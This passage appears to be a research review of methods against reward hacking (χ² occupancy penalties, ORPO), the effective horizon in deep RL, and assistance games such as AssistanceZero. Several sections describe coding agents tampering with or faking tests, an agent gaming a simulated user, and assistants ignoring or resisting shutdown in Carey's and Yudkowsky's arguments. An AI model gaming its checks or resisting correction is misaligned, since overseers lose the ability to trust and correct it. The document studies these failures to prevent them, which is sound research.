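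A simpler example shows how quickly small differences between policies can add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance at each step of making an irreversible mistake, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only about 0.004 per step. After 100 steps, the chance that the policy has made the mistake is 63% for the reference policy and 87% for the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that penalties on action distributions can't give a general guarantee. For any penalty in a broad family that includes KL and χ², at any scale, there is a problem where some policy improves the penalized score but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

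For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the state is the prompt, which the chatbot doesn't influence, and the whole answer is one action. The recommended change for ordinary RLHF is therefore just to replace KL with χ².

The objective uses χ² instead of KL because χ² penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily. If a policy spends half its time on something that the reference policy does 1% of the time, χ² is about 24 and KL is 1.6. If the reference policy does it only 0.01% of the time, χ² rises to about 2,500 and KL to 3.9. The objective takes the square root of χ², but the resulting penalty still grows tenfold, while KL little more than doubles. The heavier penalty is useful because a proxy is least trustworthy on behaviour that was rare when people designed the proxy or collected data for it.

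Occupancy measures can't be calculated exactly in a large simulator, so Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) estimates the penalty. It runs both policies and trains a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell which policy produced each state and action. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d = log(μ/μ₀), so e^d is how many times as often the new policy visits that state and action as the other policy does. The average of e^d − 1 over the new policy's visits estimates χ². ORPO then subtracts λ × e^d / √χ² from the proxy reward at each step, and PPO trains the policy on the result. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty because e^d can become enormous, and without the cap, numerical errors stopped the training.

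### Results in five environments

Besides traffic and insulin, they tested a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For RLHF, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model as the proxy, and used a much larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty size for each method. Higher is better.

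| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
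| χ² on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five tasks. Penalties on actions prevented the worst reward hacking, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks they did no better than the reference policy, within the variation between runs. Occupancy penalties did better. The best one closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the glucose task, 84% in the traffic task, and only 21% in the pandemic task. Because the best method in the pandemic task was KL on states, the evidence for occupancy measures is stronger than the evidence for χ².

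In RLHF, the difference in "true" reward between the χ² penalty (16.94 ± 0.07) and the KL penalty (16.81 ± 0.27) is smaller than the variation between KL runs. χ² has a clearer advantage in reliability. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, the worst χ² run won 52% of comparisons and the worst KL run won 12%. χ² also improved on the starting model at five of the nine penalty sizes tested, and KL at two. But the "true" reward is itself only a reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that models could hack it too with enough training.

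### Where the guarantee runs out

Nobody can measure r without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty sizes and reported the one that achieved the highest true reward, which a designer could not do in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. A designer could ask experts to judge a sample of ordinary behaviour and estimate r from that, but their judgements would be another proxy.

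A large penalty isn't always safe either. In the glucose task, the largest χ² penalty on states and actions gave −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. In theory, a penalty that large rules out reward hacking for any positive r, so the failure probably came from imperfect training or a poor estimate of the divergence.

The theorem also excludes any policy that does something the reference policy never does. If the reference is human driving, the guarantee doesn't cover a manoeuvre that no human driver makes, however useful. ORPO doesn't strictly enforce this condition. Liu and colleagues found that its policies still visited some states and actions that the reference policy never reached, which they attributed to too few discriminator updates. Training the discriminator longer made such visits much rarer.

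Even when a policy sticks to familiar behaviour, the guaranteed gain may be zero. The guarantee is positive only if the proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) times √χ², the largest proxy gain possible for that amount of departure from the reference policy. That threshold is 60% of the maximum for r = 0.8 and 95% for r = 0.3. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a problem in which a policy could improve both rewards using only familiar behaviour, but the bound was never positive. For every r they also constructed a problem in which the bound can be positive and maximizing it gives the best policy by the true reward. They respond to the first result by arguing that the method is at least safe. Keeping the reference policy gives a bound of exactly zero, so a designer who knows r and maximizes the bound can't end up below the reference. Whether the designer gains anything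 has to be tested, and in their five environments the method did improve on the reference.

A different problem is that a policy can exploit obvious flaws in the proxy and still not count as reward hacking if it does better than the reference policy, which is easy when the reference is poor. Comparing a policy with the reference does help in deciding whether to replace a system that already works, and if the reference is nearly optimal, the bound implies that the new policy will be too. But the comparison is a weak test of whether the system is doing the task as intended.

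### Stronger guarantees and repaired rewards

Liu and colleagues keep the definition but change the method. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as it can under the worst of them. This leads to a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the earlier example with r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.125 to 0.14, but with r = 0.3 there is still no guarantee. In versions of the same five environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and were competitive on the true reward. They chose r by worst-case reward, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value of r.

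Another way to limit reward hacking is to fix the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy, then collect preferences between its behaviour and the reference policy's. They use these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, then repeat the process. The method favours lowering the reward of the behaviour people disliked over raising the reward of the behaviour they preferred. In the traffic case, a few comparisons could show that blocking the ramp is bad.

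This method did better than the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties in all four non-language-model environments. It worked even with a randomly initialized reference policy, which would be useless to stay close to. But it needs information that a penalty doesn't. The preferences in these tests were also simulated from the true reward, so they lacked the shared biases of real raters.

### Agents that cheat on purpose

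Language-model agents that tamper with their own tests fit the definition only in part. For a coding agent, the proxy might be passing the tests, and the reference policy might be the model before reinforcement learning. If that model rarely alters the tests, passing them is a fairly good sign that the code works, and an agent that learns to rewrite them breaks this correlation. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) puts tampering with rewards, exploiting bugs and optimizing a poorly correlated measure in separate categories. Laidlaw's definition can cover all three because it depends on the result, not on the agent's method or intent.

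That also means the definition can miss deliberate cheating. Suppose the starting model, which serves as the reference policy, solves 40% of tasks, and the trained agent solves 55% honestly and fakes a pass on another 30%. If the true reward counts only working code, the agent has outperformed the starting model, so it isn't reward hacking under the definition. It would be if the true reward also included a large enough penalty for deception.

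A χ² penalty should discourage tampering if the starting model almost never tampers, but it would give much less protection if the starting model already did so more often. For a policy that switches entirely to one kind of behaviour, the χ² divergence from the starting model is 1/p − 1, where p is how often the starting model behaved that way. This is 9,999 if the starting model tampers 0.01% of the time, but only 19 if it tampers 5% of the time. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make agents do things that the starting model rarely managed, and the penalty is the same for a rare legitimate solution as for an equally rare form of cheating.

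Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy measures to matter more once developers trained language models over long conversations or with tools, but their own RLHF experiment used single answers. Liu and colleagues included an RLHF test with reward models of the same sizes, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test language models. None of these experiments involved an agent that could tamper with its own grader, so the case for using the χ² penalty with such an agent is still theoretical.

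### Detecting unfamiliar failures

A monitor may catch some failures that training doesn't prevent. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test safety classifiers on seven kinds of unforeseen failure. They set thresholds so that each monitor flagged only 1% of familiar, safe conversations. Adding detectors of unfamiliar text helped on average, but the monitors still caught fewer than 20% of the cases of insecure code and of deception about tool use. One detector flagged 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili, but adding 20 Swahili examples to its training data cut this to 7.6%.

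## Assistance games, AssistanceZero and when deep reinforcement learning works

Reward hacking is a danger only when training succeeds in optimizing the proxy, which it often fails to do. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions, reaches superhuman scores on some problems and learns nothing on others. Laidlaw uses the *effective horizon* to try to predict which problems it can solve. Laidlaw and co-authors later found that PPO failed at helping someone whose goal is unknown, and they developed a new algorithm for that problem.

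### Learning from random play

A game that lasts T steps and offers A actions at each step has A^T possible sequences of actions, and in the worst case an algorithm has to try about half of them. Theorists have therefore concentrated on algorithms that explore strategically, for example by seeking out situations they have rarely visited. But PPO explores largely at random, and so does DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to predict the total reward that follows each action. Both often succeed after a tiny fraction of the worst-case number of tries.

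Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, traced this to a surprising property of many games. In these games, the action that leads to the highest average score when every later move is random is also the best action for a perfect player.

A game might have ten steps, two actions at each step and one correct sequence. If every correct move earns a point until the first mistake, a correct first move followed by random play earns about 2 points on average, and a wrong first move earns none. One try of each first move is enough to tell which is correct. Awarding all the points at the end makes no difference, because the totals are the same. But if the game gives points only for a perfect sequence, random play after a correct first move wins once in 512 games, so it takes hundreds of tries to discover that the first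 move was correct.

An algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) turns this into a measure. At each step, it tries every sequence of the next k actions, plays the rest of the game at random m times after each one, and averages the scores. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on. This takes T² × A^k × m steps of play in all, which equals T² × A^H if

H = k + log_A(m).

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. In the ten-step game, it is 1 when each correct move earns a point and about 9 when only a perfect sequence earns one. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, it is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solve that game in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps.

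To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 environments from three standard collections (Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid). A program listed every state of each environment, tens of millions in some cases. In 104 environments, rating actions by random play identified an optimal policy. PPO solved 80 of those 104 (77%) but only 15 of the other 51 (29%). The table compares the effective horizon with earlier ways of predicting how many training steps PPO would need.

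| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with PPO's actual steps | Typical error, as a factor | Solved or not, correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to visit everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Steps ahead that rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Strategic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

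The effective horizon predicted PPO's difficulties about as well as DQN's results did. Its advantage over earlier measures was smaller for DQN. The correlation there was 0.74, against 0.58 for the best earlier measure, but it was hardly better at predicting whether DQN would solve an environment at all (86% against 85%). It was better than the earlier measures at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would speed up training for PPO, but worse than one of them for DQN.

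In BRIDGE, the same actions always lead to the same result, and GORP relies on this because it memorizes a single sequence of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to games with an element of chance. Its algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), also starts from random play, but trains a neural network to predict the score that follows each action in each state. The network can rate actions even in states that the algorithm has never visited. To look further ahead, SQIRL refits the predictions a few times, each time assuming that the next action will be the one with the highest predicted score instead of a random one.

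Laidlaw and his coauthors tested SQIRL on versions of BRIDGE in which each move had a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Since SQIRL uses only random play, prediction and a little lookahead, PPO and DQN may often succeed for the same reasons. SQIRL isn't a practical replacement for them, because it needed separate tuning for each environment.

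In all these games, the goal is the same in every round, so an agent can learn it from the score. An assistant's job is harder because each user wants something different.

### A goal that only the person knows

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the goal. Only the person knows θ at the start. The assistant begins with a probability for each possible goal and has to infer the actual one from the person's actions.

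Fern and colleagues published this idea in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal MDPs". Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed it independently in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Later researchers solved only small versions, typically with ten or fewer possible goals.

The assistant has a reason to find out what the person wants. Suppose a wall needs ten more blocks, with a 60% chance that they should all be stone and a 40% chance that they should all be wood. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant immediately places ten stone blocks, it can expect 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 points. If it waits for the person to place the first block and then adds nine of the same kind, it earns 9.

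*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF lacks this incentive. Raters usually compare single replies, so a chatbot that asks a useful question may lose to one that guesses confidently. Raters can also be fooled, and training then rewards answers that only look helpful. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading anyone about its progress. This assumes that the training program can supply realistic goals and score progress towards them correctly. If it uses a proxy for either, reward hacking is possible again.

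### Helping to build an unseen house

Their test was the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, in which a person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals and over 20,000 actions, though most actions are impossible at any given moment. The reward is the reduction in edit distance, the number of blocks that the players must still place or break to finish the house, so a correct change earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.

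PPO could build a house when it knew the plan, but it hardly helped when it didn't know the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because the reward is noisy, since it depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and a sensible guess about the plan will sometimes lose points. PPO has to use this reward to learn both to predict the house and to act on the prediction. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward is that most changes to the building are wrong, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing.

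AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with tree search and plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or what counts as success. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history of the game: which action to take, how much reward will follow, which block belongs at each location in the finished house, and what the person will do next.

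To choose an action, the algorithm simulates many possible futures:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that have scored well in earlier simulations and promising ones that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples a human action from the network's prediction and works out the new state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. If the network gives a 70% chance that a location should be stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 40%, it is worth −0.2.
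4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation new to the search, where the network's prediction of future reward stands in for the rest of the game. It then updates its estimates for every action along the way.

After the last simulation, the algorithm favours the actions it tried most often. Training alternates between playing games in this way and improving the network. The network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the human's actions and the true plan, which the training program provides afterwards.

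In the first test, the assistants helped a simulated human build houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO variant had extra training to place correct blocks, and its reward counted only the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. Training PPO to predict the plan as well made this variant worse, which suggests that prediction helps only if the algorithm also uses it for planning. AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so its advantage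 over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

### Simulating the builder

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with a real one, so the team compared eight human models. Two were trained purely on reward, using PPO or AlphaZero, to build houses well. They predicted people's actions very poorly, since people wander, hesitate and place blocks in an order that maximizing reward doesn't explain. They also worked much too fast, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%.

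Models trained to imitate recorded players predicted individual actions best, but they built too slowly, finishing about 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Small errors probably took them into situations unlike any in the recordings, where they made more errors. The third approach, piKL, uses the imitation model to predict likely human actions and tree search to favour those that make progress. It predicted actions almost as well as imitation alone and finished 75% of a house in ten minutes. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best with the other simulated humans, while those trained with reward-based models did worst.

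The team used the piKL human model to train the assistant for the remaining tests. They compared it with an SFT assistant, which first learned to predict the actions of simulated builders without seeing the plan and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. Working with the piKL human model, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. The SFT assistant built 3% and cut the human's actions to 241.

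Sixteen people then took part in a study in which each built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The team balanced the order of the last four to allow for practice effects and did not tell participants which helper they had. Participants rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of AssistanceZero's behaviours impressed them, especially its response to corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

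These results show that the method can help real people with goals it has not seen, but the comparison with SFT is uneven. All the human recordings came from 18 building sessions by five people, and an expert helped in only half. The SFT assistant therefore had nine sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as necessary with an exact score. Learning through simulated practice is arguably the point of the method, but it requires a simulator and a reward of known form. Few real tasks have a measure of progress as clear as the number of blocks left to change.

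The study also leaves the case against RLHF largely untested, because it did not include a full RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would have had to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and that it is hard to say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. They add that SFT alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models. Raters could have compared longer stretches of play instead, although that would have departed from the usual RLHF procedure for chatbots.

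AssistanceZero isn't guaranteed to find a good way to cooperate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game in which the person makes one move, the assistant responds, and they play again. In the long run, the pair earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real users won't do.

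### Would the assistant let people stop it?

Supporters of assistance games also hope that this approach will keep powerful AI systems under human control. An assistant that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order is evidence that its plan is bad. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this reason can disappear when the assistant's model contains a mistake.

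In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the assistant calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty assistant calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, and ignores any order to stop. In 5% of cases, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50 points. This alone reduces the person's average payoff by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the person could gain at best. A shutdown command that the assistant must obey solves the problem, unless the assistant can find a way around it. An incorrect prior can have the same effect as the sign error.

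*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes to other assumptions can also remove the incentive to defer. The usual argument for deference assumes that the game is played once, the person is rational and feedback has no downside.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that an assistant's uncertainty about human values gives only temporary protection. He argues that an assistant that wants more information about those values can resist shutdown, collect the information and then act on its conclusions. If its method of learning values is wrong, its conclusions will be wrong too, and by then it will have no reason to listen to anyone. Scott Alexander sets out the argument, with replies from Russell, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

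Russell answered that this requires the assistant to be certain of something false. He argued that if its prior gives some probability to every goal people might have, it will act cautiously and ask permission while it is uncertain. If its conclusion is only slightly wrong, so that people get 99.9% of the possible value, they will probably still be much better off than without it. Yudkowsky replied that an assistant stops asking when more evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it, even if it is uncertain, and that any learning rule anyone can now write down would lead it to values far from human ones. Alexander concluded that the disagreement depends on whether an assistant could acquire a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

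Russell is right that a broad prior removes the simplest failures, but it doesn't correct a wrong model of how people's behaviour relates to their goals. An assistant that mistakes a habit for a preference may become more confident in its error as it sees more of the habit. Alexander also said that nobody knew how to build this kind of uncertainty into a system trained by deep learning. AssistanceZero does this with a network that keeps an explicit probability for every block. But the network learned those probabilities from a collection of known houses, and no experiment included an order to shut down.

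### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version of assistance games for language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the goal would be a written task description that the simulated user sees but the assistant doesn't. A language model would play the user, perhaps after training on real conversations, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of hidden tests. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about unclear requests and to fix bugs that the user hadn't noticed. A judge that reads the task description is harder to fool than a user who doesn't check the work, but its score is still a proxy.

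Suh, Raj and colleagues have since tried much of this approach in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train small language models in conversations of up to five turns, where the simulated user and the judges knew the user's intention but the assistant did not. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a language model told to act as a user won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained version. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the trained assistant won 58%. As in Minecraft, the gain depended on a human model built from human data. They did not use tree search, so their experiment tests the proposed training set-up but not AssistanceZero's planning.

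A simulated user can also be too helpful. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user revealed another part of its hidden goal whenever the agent asked if there was anything to add. The agent learned to repeat that vague question, a form of reward hacking, until the researchers made the simulated user stricter.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) introduce REVOIR, a system that plans, as AssistanceZero does, but without the training. They consider existing algorithms for assistance games, including Laidlaw's, unsuited to goals and messages in ordinary language. REVOIR uses a language model to list what the user might mean and estimate how likely each meaning is. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and asks it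 only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. In a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

Dragan has also worked on assistants that help people without inferring their goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about changes and to leave important decisions to the user. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.
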